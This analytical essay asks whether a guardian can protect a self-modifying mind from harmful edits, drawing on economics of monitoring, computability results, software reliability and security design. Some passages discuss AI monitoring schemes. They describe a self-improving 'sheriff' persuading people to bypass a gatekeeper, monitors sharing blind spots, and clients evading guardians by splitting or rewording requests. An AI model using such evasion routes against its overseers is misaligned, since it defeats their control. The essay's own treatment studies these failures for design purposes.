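ShardPhoenix asked about a "perfect" regulator, and the objection is strongest for that case. A perfect guardian makes no errors in any state, so testing alone can't assure the appointing self that a guardian is perfect unless it covers every state. In principle, a general proof could remove the need for such testing. Mathematicians can prove that long multiplication always gives the right product, even for numbers nobody has ever multiplied, but only because they have an exact definition of the right product. Someone with an equally exact definition of the right restriction could adopt that definition as the rule, and the guardian would only have to apply it.

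An agent can do better with an imperfect guardian than with a fixed rule. In the squared-loss model, the fixed rule has an expected loss of 4. Suppose two people are willing to serve as guardian, one with an expected loss of 1 and the other with an expected loss of 3, and the appointing self can't tell which is better. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its expected loss is 2, half that of the rule.

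Choosing takes more skill if one of the candidates is dangerous. If the candidates' losses are 1 and 10, choosing by coin toss gives an expected loss of 5.5, which is worse than the rule. The guardian is then worth having only if the appointing self picks the better candidate more than two thirds of the time. So the knowledge it needs depends on how bad the worst plausible candidate is, but it is still far less than it would need to write f. Picking one of eight candidates takes three yes-or-no answers, while writing "allow" or "forbid" for each of 1,000 states takes 1,000.

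### One appointment and many temptations

The weakness version of the objection is that a lapse may also spoil the choice of a guardian, regardless of what the appointing self knows. The commenter who took Miller's side had in effect already answered this by arguing that an agent has to choose well only once to get protection, rather than every time without it.

Suppose a person faces 5,000 decisions, about one a week for 96 years, and has a 0.1 percent chance of a ruinous lapse at each. The chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or 99.3 percent. Appointing a guardian at the start seems much safer if that appointment has a 5 percent chance of going wrong. Without a guardian, the chance of at least one lapse passes 5 percent after 52 decisions, so the appointment would be the safer choice within about a year.

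People can also choose a calm moment to appoint a guardian, as Ulysses did. They could require themselves to confirm the choice on three separate days. If each day carried an independent 5 percent chance of a lapse, they would lapse on all three days in only 1 of 8,000 cases.

The comparison leaves out the guardian's own mistakes, which can recur throughout the agent's life. The table adds them, on the assumption that a bad appointment always ends in ruin.

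| Arrangement | Chance of ruin over 5,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| No guardian | 99.3% |
| Guardian who stops every lapse | 5.0% |
| Guardian who misses 1 lapse in 100 | 9.6% |
| Guardian who misses 1 lapse in 10 | 42.4% |

A guardian can also cause ruin directly, for example by forbidding an edit that the person needs to survive. To keep the lifetime risk of this below 5 percent, the guardian must make such a mistake less than once in about 97,000 decisions.

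A bad guardian is also bad whatever state the person is in. This matters most if lapses are harmful but not ruinous. The unprotected person has five lapses on average in 5,000 decisions, which is 5 units of harm if each lapse does one unit. A bad guardian who spoils half of all decisions does 2,500 units of harm, so a 5 percent chance of appointing one means 125 units of harm on average, 25 times as much as the lapses. The one-appointment argument therefore supports a guardian for choices that an agent can't recover from, but it fails for most others.

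The argument also gives no reason to prefer guardians to advance restrictions, because a person can write a rule in one good moment too. And it applies only to temporary lapses. Someone with a settled but mistaken belief about themselves will hold it on all three days of confirmation, however calm they are.

### A savings account with a self-chosen penalty

The economist Anett John found evidence of such mistaken beliefs in a field experiment with 913 people in low-income areas of the southern Philippines (*When Commitment Fails*, 2018). A local bank sent marketers to help people plan for a large expense, such as school fees or house repairs. Each plan had a target amount, a date three to six months away, and a schedule of equal deposits. The bank also offered everyone a free ordinary savings account containing 100 pesos, then worth about $2.40.

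John randomly assigned half of the sample to a group that could make the plan binding. People who accepted had to make their deposits every week or every two weeks. If they fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account, gave a penalty to charity, and returned the rest of the money. Clients set their own penalty when they signed, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on their target. The opening deposit was at least as large as the minimum penalty, so the bank could always collect that much.

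Marketers offered this account to 423 people, and 114 opened one. Of those, 51 completed their plan and 63 (55 percent) defaulted. The defaulters lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

Defaulting isn't always a sign of a bad choice, since a sensible saver may have to stop when somebody falls ill. But bad luck should cause defaults at a fairly steady rate, and 35 of the 63 defaulters made no deposit after the first. A follow-up survey found that emergencies struck at a rate of about 2.8 percent a week. Even if every emergency had forced a default, only about three of the 114 clients would have stopped after the first deposit. The contract let people withdraw without a penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a natural disaster, but no client did so.

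John thinks that many clients chose penalties too small to influence them. Eighty percent chose the minimum. She explains this with a model in which a client earns 1 in each period and wants something that costs p and is worth b. As in the model by Amador and colleagues, β is the weight that the tempted self gives to the future. With a chance λ of losing a period's income, the tempted self will save only if the penalty is at least

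(p − 1) − β[λ(p − 1) + (1 − λ)(b − 1)].

The minimum penalty is the amount the client must set aside today, minus the expected benefit tomorrow as the tempted self sees it. If p is 1.6, b is 2, λ is 0.05 and β is 0.5, the penalty must be at least 0.11. A client who believes that their β will be 0.6 calculates that 0.012 is enough and agrees to that penalty. When the deposit is due, they find paying the penalty more attractive than saving, so they default. Even a client who believes that β will be 0.51 agrees to only 0.10 and also defaults. In this model, any overconfidence leads the client to choose a penalty that is too small, so a contract that could have helped them save only costs them money.

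Her data fit this explanation, though not conclusively. She classified people as present-biased if they demanded a larger reward for waiting a month from today than for waiting a month from a later date. To measure how well people knew their own weakness, she asked how they would ideally spread ten free restaurant dinners over two years, and how they would be tempted to spread them. Present-biased people who admitted to more temptation were less likely to open the account, and chose higher penalties if they did. But the results on penalties come from only 109 clients, and the waiting question identified only about 17 percent of the whole sample as present-biased.

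The account was still a success by the usual measure. The group that could open one saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, which saved 27. Two thirds of the clients who finished their plans signed up for a possible second round. But an average gain can hide losses for most of those who sign, and John found similar patterns in other studies. In an earlier Philippine study, smokers could deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. The offer raised the quitting rate by 3 percentage points, but 66 percent of those who accepted it failed the test. In another study, workers had a contract that halved their daily pay if they missed a target they had set themselves, and they met it 97.4 percent of the time. Their targets were cautious and the stakes were high.

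### From contracts to guardians

A savings contract is an advance restriction, so its failures are mainly evidence against writing one's own rules. But the clients failed because they misjudged themselves, and people who appoint a guardian must also judge themselves when they decide how much power it should have and which decisions it should cover. Someone who thinks a 150-peso penalty will keep them saving may also think that a friend who can only give advice will keep them from a dangerous edit.

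A guardian with enough power can correct this kind of mistake, whereas the contract couldn't. The bank had to apply the penalty the client had chosen, even after it was obviously not working. A guardian could have noticed the first missed deposit and raised the penalty, or asked the client's employer to pay part of the wages straight into the account. The appointing self then doesn't need to predict exactly how strong its temptation will be, as long as it gives the guardian more power than it expects to be necessary. An overconfident person may be unwilling to give that much.

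John's model also implies that someone else can sometimes set the strength of a restraint better than the client can. A higher minimum penalty helps overconfident people if it gets them to keep the contract or deters them from signing. It hurts them if they sign and the penalty is still too low to stop them from defaulting, because they then lose more. It also hurts people who know themselves well, since they would have chosen the right penalty without it. An outsider who sets the minimum therefore needs to know roughly how overconfident the clients are.

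The experiment involved small sums, and people might take more care over a guardian for their own mind. They would also have less opportunity to learn from mistakes, because a client who loses a day's wage can pick a higher penalty next time, but an agent whose guardian fails to stop an irreversible edit may never get to choose another. In her 2015 draft of the paper, John considered why people keep misjudging their self-control despite years of experience. They may know that they can't save alone but not how large a penalty would get them to save. They may blame a failure on a bad month for business, or plan in a calm moment and forget how differently they choose under stress.

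## Who checks the guardian

According to the regress version of the relocation objection, a guardian who may go bad needs a checker too. A human guardian may take a bribe or give in to the same temptation as the person he protects. An AI guardian that can rewrite itself may make the kind of edit it is meant to prevent.

The argument rests on four premises:

1. An agent is safe only if a safe checker watches it.
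2. Every checker is an agent of this kind.
3. Checking never runs in a circle.
4. The number of checkers is finite.

If all four hold, the series must end with a checker that nobody watches. That checker is unsafe, so the one below it has no safe checker and is unsafe too. The same reasoning applies to each checker further down and finally to the agent itself.

An endless series would not make anyone safe either, because the first premise would hold whether every checker in the series were safe or every one were unsafe. The same is true of a circle. Three guards who watch one another may all be honest because each fears the next, or all corrupt because each knows that the next will say nothing.

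The best-known statement of the problem, "who will guard the guards themselves?" (*quis custodiet ipsos custodes*), comes from the sixth satire of Juvenal, a Roman poet of the first and second centuries. Friends advise a husband to lock up his wife and guard her to prevent adultery, and the speaker answers that a clever wife will start with the guards. In a longer version that survives in one Oxford manuscript, the guards keep her secrets in exchange for sex. They fail because they bargain with the person they are watching, and such bargains also threaten several solutions that economists have proposed.

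In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) contrasted Juvenal's question with a passage in Plato's *Republic*. In the passage, Socrates says that the guardians of a city must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Judging from newspapers, Hurwicz thought present-day guardians need plenty of oversight, and he remarked that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Yet people enforce many rules fairly well, so at least one premise of this regress argument must often be false.

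### A checker with a stake

In a 1972 paper about firms, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who would monitor the monitor. They started with the temptation to shirk when working in a team. Suppose two partners share their income equally, and an extra hour of one partner's work would earn the business $40 but cost him $30 in effort. The hour is worth working, but he would receive only $20 of the $40, so he doesn't work it. The partners could hire a monitor to stop this, but the monitor might shirk too.

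Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting the monitor keep whatever remains after the workers are paid, so that nobody needs to watch the monitor. If a team produces $1,000 a day and its wages come to $800, the monitor earns $200. If the monitor slacks off and output falls to $900, the monitor bears the whole $100 loss.

In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (working paper 2010, journal article 2012), Rahman objected that an owner like this may cheat the workers. If a worker's pay depends on the owner confirming that the work was done, the owner can save money by not confirming it. The worker can retaliate only if the two will deal with each other again.

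The surplus is also hard to define when the job is to protect somebody's mind. A guardian who receives a tenth of the protected person's income for life has good reason to forbid an edit that would make the person idle, but also to allow one that would make them work sixteen hours a day and care about little else. A stake can end the series of guardians checking guardians only if its value depends on how well the guardian carries out what the appointing self wanted, and few payments meet that condition.

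### Testing the checker

Rahman's own solution keeps the monitor and the owner separate. Ann owns a restaurant and is too busy to compare the till with the bills every night, so she hires Bob to do it. If she pays him a bonus whenever he reports a mismatch, he will report one every night without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count the money.

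Ann can solve this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob can't be sure of his wage unless he counts.

The payments have to be large enough to stop Bob from guessing. If Ann takes money on one night in a hundred and Bob values the effort of counting at $50, the break-even payments are $5,000 for correctly reporting a mismatch and $50.51 for correctly reporting that all is well. Bob then expects $100 a night if he counts, or $50 after subtracting his effort. He also expects $50 if he doesn't count and always gives the same report, so Ann has to pay slightly more. The payment for passing a test has to grow as tests become rarer, and Rahman acknowledges that real employers may be unable to pay that much.

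Many organisations run such tests. American airport security superimposes images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers on patrol to see whether the officers would turn them in, and government investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the guards.

Rahman also addressed the regress. If the monitor departs from his instructions in a way that would show up in some situation the owner can arrange, the owner can test for it and withhold the monitor's pay. If the departure would never show up whatever anyone did, the monitor must still be catching the workers just as well, so the owner can let him carry on. He might later depart from the new routine too, but if there are only finitely many routines, for example, the series ends at one from which he would gain nothing by an undetectable departure.

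Someone appointing a guardian could leave a lawyer a sealed list of edits they know to be harmful, and the lawyer could mix requests for these edits with genuine requests. This would show whether the guardian reads the requests, though not how it would judge an edit nobody foresaw. The tests also have to stay secret. Rahman concedes his contracts fail if the people involved share what they know, and here the lawyer could sell the list to the guardian.

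### Consciences, machines and voters

Hurwicz thought the series of guardians could end in several places. Some enforcement needs no human guardian. Spikes at the unauthorised exit of a car park slash the tyres of any car that drives over them, and an island too far from shore to swim from holds a prisoner who has no boat. Nobody can bribe the spikes, but they would also slash the tyres of an ambulance.

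He put more weight on people he called intervenors, whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or respect to discourage it in others. He thought they might be rare, but that well-functioning societies try to choose judges and rulers from among them. He believed Glaucon had assumed that every guardian was an intervenor.

Other checkers may behave well out of self-interest. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Senior judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests. These officials were unelected, but the sting helped their careers and protected them from blame. Voters can also act as a check by removing a supervisor who tolerates corrupt police. The checking then runs in a loop, since the police guard the voters, the voters guard the supervisors, and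 the supervisors guard the police. Hurwicz also described a circle of three guards, where the first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. The circle works if watching someone is enough to keep them honest.

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, doubted that a circle of guardians would stay honest, because each has some indirect control over his own checker and they may collude. He then proved that collusion can also ruin a straight chain, even if the chain never ends and only neighbours collude. In his model, someone may commit a crime, and the first guardian can pay to investigate and then make an accusation. A second guardian can investigate whether the first had any evidence, a third can investigate the second, and so on. Investigations sometimes miss guilt. A guardian who finds wrongdoing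 can offer to hide it for a bribe, and no guardian has an ethical motive.

Honesty gets more expensive at each step. To prevent a bribe, the reward for exposing someone has to be at least as large as the punishment that the person would pay to avoid. But a large reward tempts guardians to accuse people without investigating, and only the risk of a heavy punishment deters them. The next guardian's reward must then match that punishment. If c is the cost of an investigation, λ the chance that it finds real guilt, and R the largest reward that society can afford, then rewards must grow at each step by a factor of at least

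1 / (1 − (1 − λ)c/R).

If λ is one half and c is a tenth of R, the rewards must grow by about 5.3 percent at each step. A reward that starts at c would exceed R within 45 steps. Society can't pay that much, so at some point in the chain a guardian won't investigate honestly. The guardian before it then has no reason to investigate honestly either, and the same is true of each earlier guardian, back to the first.

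Strulovici's result is strong evidence against a chain of hired guardians who care only about money. It has little bearing on a chain that includes one honest friend, and he thinks it underlines the importance of ethical behaviour, which Hurwicz's intervenors supply. The proof also depends on investigations being fallible. If they are infallible (λ = 1), the growth factor is 1 and rewards need not rise.

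### Watching one another

Two people who can edit their own minds might act as each other's guardians. If each lapses on one day in a hundred and the lapses are independent, both lapse on the same day only once in 10,000 days on average, or about every 27 years. The arrangement fails when something tempts both at once, such as a popular new edit. Each might then approve the other's request in return for approval of their own.

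In one scheme, a group of AI systems of similar ability, say twenty, agree on standards of behaviour and share a pool of computing power. A simple gatekeeper program controls the pool. It only applies fixed rules, such as releasing computing time when every member has signed a request, and does not judge anyone's conduct. Each member has a monitor, a program that can read that member's internal workings. All the members, including the one it will watch, inspect the monitor's code before the gatekeeper starts it. The monitor expires after a set number of days, and a newer one replaces it.

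If a monitor reports a breach, the gatekeeper shifts computing power to a "sheriff", a program whose only task is to stop the offender. The sheriff is the weak point because, to overtake a rapidly self-improving offender, it may have to improve itself until no member can understand its code. It might then persuade people to bypass the gatekeeper and give it everything. The scheme relies on the sheriff's task being short and narrow, which leaves less room for value drift, a gradual change in what an agent wants that its earlier self would not have endorsed.

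The members also have to stay roughly equal. If the other nineteen lend the sheriff 90 percent of their computing power, it has about 17 times as much as one member. An offender that learns to use its share a thousand times more efficiently would still have about 58 times the sheriff's effective computing power, unless the gatekeeper can cut off the machines the offender runs on.

### Supervisors that rewrite themselves

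The guardian may change as much as the agent it checks. A 2026 preprint by Gumbau Mezquita, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, presents a proof that a tower of such guardians never yields a general guarantee of safety. The guardians in the tower are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation that any computer can.

The proof builds on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers any property of what programs do, such as being safe, that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property. For any program A, one can write a second program that runs A and then behaves safely. If A never finishes, the second program never does anything, which counts here as unsafe. A perfect test for safety would therefore reveal whether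 A finishes, and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to programs that modify themselves. Some keep their status when they change, so that safe ones stay safe and unsafe ones stay unsafe, while others don't. Rice's theorem therefore covers this property, and no procedure can always predict whether a program has it. The same problem arises for a supervisor that rewrites itself and for any supervisor placed above it. A finite tower of supervisors always has an unverified one at the top, and an infinite tower has no level at which the problem goes away. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that the regress is a single obstruction that recurs at every level.

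The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every supervisor is Turing-complete and can rewrite itself.
- The effect of a rewrite depends only on what the program does, not on how somebody wrote it.
- Rewriting makes at least one safe program unsafe, and it doesn't make a program that does nothing safe.
- A guarantee means a procedure that gives the right answer in advance for every program of this kind.

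The last assumption matters most to someone choosing a guardian. Rice's theorem rules out a method that can verify the behavior of every program, but people can still prove things about a particular one. For example, a program that refuses every request never approves a harmful edit. The agent needs a guarantee only for the guardian it appoints, so it can choose one whose behavior can be proved.

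The preprint also overstates what follows when people already know that a system is safe. Its corollary is that no procedure can tell whether such a system will stay safe after its next change, but its own example contradicts this. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the change makes it answer only the input zero. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so a procedure that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The corollary does hold for some other changes. If a change stops a program from answering wherever it used to answer "no", a safe program stays safe only if it never answered "no", and no procedure can determine that for every program.

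The theorem does not apply to a guardian that can't modify itself. Such a guardian can't become unsafe by rewriting itself, so one verification is enough. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a certificate can last once a system's behaviour has stopped changing. Obtaining the certificate may still be hard. One can in principle check a finite system by going through every case, but it may have too many cases to check in practice, as chess has too many positions. Human guardians aren't fixed in this way, since people learn and age.

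A guardian can also escape the problem by checking only a decidable property, one that a procedure can always settle. Such a guardian could check whether a program's description has at most 100 states, or whether a requested edit is on a list of forty approved edits. Gumbau Mezquita replies that weak checkers are easy to evade. If a checker looks only at a system's behaviour on certain inputs, a change can leave that behaviour unchanged and do harm on some other input.

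This is a good objection to a guardian that samples behaviour, but not to the list of approved edits, because a harmful change gets through only if someone put it on the list. The preprint acknowledges that the theorem may not apply to a system limited to a small, fixed set of modifications, though such a system would lose some ability to improve. The preprint also discusses requiring the agent to attach a proof that an action is safe. The guardian then only has to check the proof, which usually takes far less ability than finding one. It will have to refuse some good edits that nobody can prove safe, but an agent that mainly fears irreversible mistakes may accept that.

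### A top that nobody can certify

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), also a preprint, describes a regress that doesn't require self-modification or an endless series of checkers. Mahran describes a checker by the distinctions it can draw. Suppose a judge marks solutions to a sum. Each solution has either valid or flawed reasoning and a digit from 0 to 9 as its answer, which makes twenty possible solutions. A judge who reads only the answers sorts them into ten pairs and can't tell a sound solution from one that reached the right answer by luck.

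Certifying that this judge is good enough takes a sharper judge, who in turn needs a sharper one. The series is finite because each sharper judge has to split at least one group, so going from ten groups to twenty takes at most ten steps. But according to Mahran, the series has no grounding. Nobody can certify that the judge at the top draws every distinction that matters, because the certifier would have to draw them all too.

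An agent can recognise a guardian that is less discerning than itself. It can recognise a more discerning one only if the guardian reacts differently to two things that look the same to the agent, and even then the agent doesn't learn which reaction was right. Suppose two edits meant to ease grief look identical to the agent, and the guardian allows one and forbids the other. The guardian may have noticed that the second also dulls affection, or it may have been in a bad mood.

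Over time, anyone may be able to see the difference. A year later, the person who bought the second edit may have stopped visiting their children. Mahran's model leaves this out because it assumes that agents carry nothing over from one test to the next. But if an edit is irreversible, the evidence may arrive too late to help the person who needed it.

Both preprints are about whether anyone can certify a guardian, but the first premise of the regress is about whether the guardian is safe. A guardian can be reliable even if no one can prove it. An agent that writes its own restrictions also depends on an uncertified judge, itself. The lack of a certified judge at the top is therefore no reason to prefer advance restrictions to a guardian.

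### Three imperfect checkers

An agent that can't be certain of preventing failure may still be able to make it rare. Suppose several guardians review the agent's requested edits in turn, each seeing only what the previous one let through, and each catches 90 percent of the harmful edits that reach it. Out of 1,000 harmful edits, one guardian would miss 100, two would miss 10, and three would miss 1. A fourth would prevent less than one more, and at some point the harm prevented by another guardian no longer justifies adding it.

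These figures hold only if the guardians' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that 2 percent of harmful edits are invisible to all three, perhaps because they are copies of the same AI model. The share that all three miss then can't fall below 2 percent, twenty times the earlier figure. If each guardian catches 90 percent of all harmful edits, the three together miss 2.05 percent, and adding a hundred more guardians with the same blind spot would only lower this to 2 percent. No single guardian's record would reveal the problem, because each catches 90 percent whether or not they share a blind spot.

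A worse guardian with different blind spots would help more. If a fourth guardian catches only half of the harmful edits that reach it, including half of the invisible ones, the total falls to about 1.03 percent. In a related result, Mahran proves that adding a monitor lets a group tell more inputs apart only if the new monitor distinguishes two inputs that no existing member distinguishes. He cites research in which consulting one AI judge repeatedly added little when its errors were correlated, and other research in which the mistakes of leading AI models became more alike as the models grew more capable.

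### Which premise each solution rejects

The regress argument works only if its premises hold at every level, so a single exception can end the series. The solutions differ in where the exception lies.

| Solution | Premise it rejects | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The last checker keeps the surplus | An agent is safe only if a safe checker watches it | The surplus doesn't measure what the appointing self wanted |
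| The last checker is an intervenor | An agent is safe only if a safe checker watches it | The appointing self mistakes a corrupt person for an honest one |
| An owner tests the checker | An agent is safe only if a safe checker watches it (the owner's own interest is enough) | Someone reveals the tests, or the owner can't afford the payments |
| A mechanical device or a guardian that can't change | Every checker is an agent of the same kind | The task needs judgement that nobody built in |
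| Voters, a circle of guards or mutual supervision | Checking never runs in a circle | The checkers collude or fail together |

Rejecting the premise that the number of checkers is finite doesn't solve the problem by itself, since Strulovici's chain is endless and still fails. Using several imperfect guardians in a row doesn't fit in the table, because it changes the aim from safety to a low enough chance of harm. An agent with that aim can stop adding guardians when the next one would reduce that chance too little to be worth adding, if the agent has some idea of which mistakes the guardians share.

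## A guardian that is well tested and widely understood

ShardPhoenix, who raised the relocation objection, also conceded that a publicly available and widely used regulator would be well tested, and that people would thoroughly understand how it worked and what its effects were. This answers part of the objection, because the clients of a public guardian can share the work of finding its flaws, whereas someone who writes private restrictions for their own mind has to do it alone. Suppose a proper examination takes 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one expert's time. Hardly anyone could spend that long checking rules that only they will use, but divided among 100,000 clients it comes to 12 minutes each.

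ShardPhoenix thought any modification that stabilises a mind would have the same advantage, so a published set of rules would also gain from wide use. Wide use is a reason to prefer public arrangements to private ones, but not by itself a reason to prefer guardians to rules. A public guardian may attract many users more easily, though, because it can hold each client to standards that the client registered on joining, while a published rule about how much ambition people may give up will suit some of them badly.

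Each client still has to decide whether they want what the guardian does. They may also assume that someone else has read the guardian's code, and if all 100,000 do, perhaps nobody has read it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a guardian has decided n requests without a failure. If it fails independently on each request with probability p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so after n requests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

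After 3,000 decisions without a failure, the upper bound on the guardian's failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A client who makes a dozen requests of the guardian in a lifetime then has at most about a 1.2 percent risk of a failure, which many people would accept. Among a million such clients, the same rate would mean 12,000 failures. A single failure in the 3,000 decisions would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

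A widely used guardian can be tested much faster. Confirming that a guardian makes fewer than one ruinous mistake in 97,000 decisions, the standard for a lifetime of weekly requests, takes about 290,000 trials without one. A private guardian with one client who asks once a week would take more than 5,000 years to reach that number, while a public guardian with 100,000 such clients would take three weeks.

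Some users need much lower failure rates than that, and engineers who build aircraft controls have the same difficulty. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They remarked that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

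A guardian with ten million clients would accumulate 10 billion hours of operation in six weeks. But those clients would be relying on it during the test, so they would discover its failures by being harmed by them.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t. Ten years without failure therefore give even odds of another ten years, a 1 in 11 chance of another hundred, and a 1 in 1,001 chance of another ten thousand. The nearly immortal people in Wright's novel would need a guardian to last at least ten thousand years.

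An observer can do better by starting with good reasons for confidence, such as the maker's earlier successes. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that these would add much. If a maker's last n products all met the required standard and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90 percent after eight successes in a row.

Repairing faults as they appear also brings smaller gains in reliability over time. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time between failures was about 289 units of running time after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Reliability improved less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, soon leaving only rare ones to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused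 an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only evidence that it hasn't is another long period without failure. A guardian that its makers update every month therefore never has more than a month's record in its current form.

Computers have since made testing much easier. Looking back, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible, but that this shifted the doubt to other questions, including whether the part of the test that identifies the right answers is reliable. They also denied having set any fixed numerical limit, since what testers can establish depends on the system and the evidence.

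The rule of three assumes that somebody recognises every failure, and this assumption is especially weak for guardians. When an aircraft computer fails, investigators can usually see that something went wrong. But a harmful edit can leave the client satisfied, so the guardian's makers may count the failure as a success.

### Records from other people's minds

A guardian's clean record applies only to the conditions in which it has operated. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that engineers had no way to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another.

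Most of a guardian's early clients will have ordinary, unedited minds. Suppose that only 1 percent of its 3,000 clean decisions concerned people who had already changed themselves. That leaves 30 trials for such people, and the rule of three then puts the upper bound on its error rate at about 1 in 10. Even pooling those 30 may be a mistake, because someone who has doubled their memory and someone who no longer feels fear have little in common. A guardian that correctly interprets hesitation as doubt in ordinary clients may misread a client who has removed hesitation.

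Random tests resemble requests from someone who isn't looking for the guardian's mistakes, but a later self that wants a forbidden edit can reword the request or split it into parts until something gets through. If the guardian wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 versions at random, someone who tries 3,000 versions has a 95 percent chance of success. Limiting the number of requests would help, but it would also restrict people who ask in good faith.

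In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) reviewed the work of "tiger teams", groups of experts who test a system by trying to break into it. Every attempt he knew of had succeeded. He added that if one failed, people still wouldn't know whether the system was secure, because the result would depend on how good the team was.

### Small enough to analyse

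Anderson recommended understanding the protective mechanism instead. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them might write programs to steal secrets. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism between every program and everything the program might try to use. When a program tries to read a file, for example, the monitor checks a table of what the user may do with that file, then allows or blocks the attempt.

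Anderson required three things of the mechanism:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It operates on every attempt, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

He showed how a Honeywell computer failed. It confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but switched off most of this protection when the operating system was carrying out a task for the user, so the protection didn't operate on every attempt. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor wouldn't solve the problem, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

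A guardian of somebody's mind needs the same properties. If it reviews surgery but not drugs, the client can get a similar result with drugs. If the client can cancel the arrangement, as one reader believed people could in Wright's novel, the client can easily tamper with it. And if nobody can analyse the guardian, its clients can judge it only by its record.

A small guardian is much easier to test completely. If it considers only 20 yes-or-no facts, a computer that checks 1,000 combinations a second can confirm in under 18 minutes that the guardian never approves an edit that disables the undo. With 100 facts, a computer that checks a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years.

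A mathematical proof can sometimes cover all the combinations at once. Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that this is practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. Littlewood and Strigini added that a proof concerns a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that the description may be wrong. For example, engineers might prove that a guardian never approves an edit classified as permanent, but a new drug might still be misclassified.

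### Simplicity against judgement

Anderson's monitor looks up what each user may do, without making any judgements of its own. It is like a very reliable version of Ulysses's crew, because it enforces restrictions that somebody else set in advance.

The two advantages that the commenters claimed for guardians are hard to combine. Miller wanted a guardian because it could judge situations that nobody had foreseen, and ShardPhoenix thought that people could thoroughly understand a public one. A guardian that applies a short list of rules is the easiest to understand, but it can exercise little judgement beyond those rules. It would forbid a personality-altering edit even to a client whose brain disease nothing else could stop. A guardian wise enough to make the exception has to weigh facts that its designers never listed, and nobody can work through all its possible decisions in advance.

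Engineers have sometimes given up capability for this reason. In *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991) described a computer for critical control tasks. They required techniques that mathematics could describe completely, because engineers could study the performance of more powerful or flexible ones only by simulation and testing.

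People can know a guardian's goals, usual reasons and past decisions, as they know a judge's, without being able to predict every future decision. This partial understanding is enough to choose a guardian sensibly, but it falls well short of the complete analysis that Anderson required.

A client could also divide the job between a small monitor and a wiser guardian. The monitor would enforce a few rules that people can verify, such as "no edit without a stored copy of the earlier mind" and "no edit that gives the client control of the monitor". The guardian would decide everything those rules left open. Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommend putting the functions that matter most for safety into separate, simple subsystems. They also cite draft British guidelines for nuclear power stations, under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in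 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate protection.

Dividing the job makes the wise guardian's mistakes less harmful, because the client can recover from most of them. The division works less well when no stored copy would help. If the monitor lets the wise guardian override the monitor's rules in an emergency, a client that deceives the wise guardian gets past both. If the monitor doesn't allow this, it will sometimes block an edit that the client needs to survive.

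### Gaps that everyone can see

When the public understands how a guardian makes decisions, the later self does too, and can use that knowledge to get around the guardian. If a published rule says the guardian must review any edit that changes more than 1 percent of a person's neural connections, someone who wants a larger change can make it through a series of edits just below the limit. Similarly, if the guardian is known to approve anything a client requests calmly on three separate days, a determined client can pretend to be calm each time.

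Security engineers usually prefer to publish their designs anyway. *Protection of Information*, a summary of the standard design principles, includes "open design" on the grounds that hiding a mechanism doesn't make it secure. Attackers tend to learn how a mechanism works even if its owners don't publish it, and publishing it lets honest people find and report the flaws too. A safe maker can publish the design of a lock because the security depends on the combination, which each owner can change.

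A guardian may have no equivalent of a lock's secret combination. If its decisions depend only on published reasons, anyone who knows those reasons can work out which requests will succeed. The makers could keep some test cases secret, or let the guardian choose unpredictably which small edits to examine. If it examines one in ten at random and recognises the pattern whenever it looks, a client who needs 50 small edits has about a 0.5 percent chance of making them all unnoticed, even if the client knows the policy.

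Publication helps most when the makers can repair a gap before many people use it. But the guardian must build a new track record after each repair, and the person who finds a gap may do so by making an edit that can't be undone.

### When the same guardian fails everywhere

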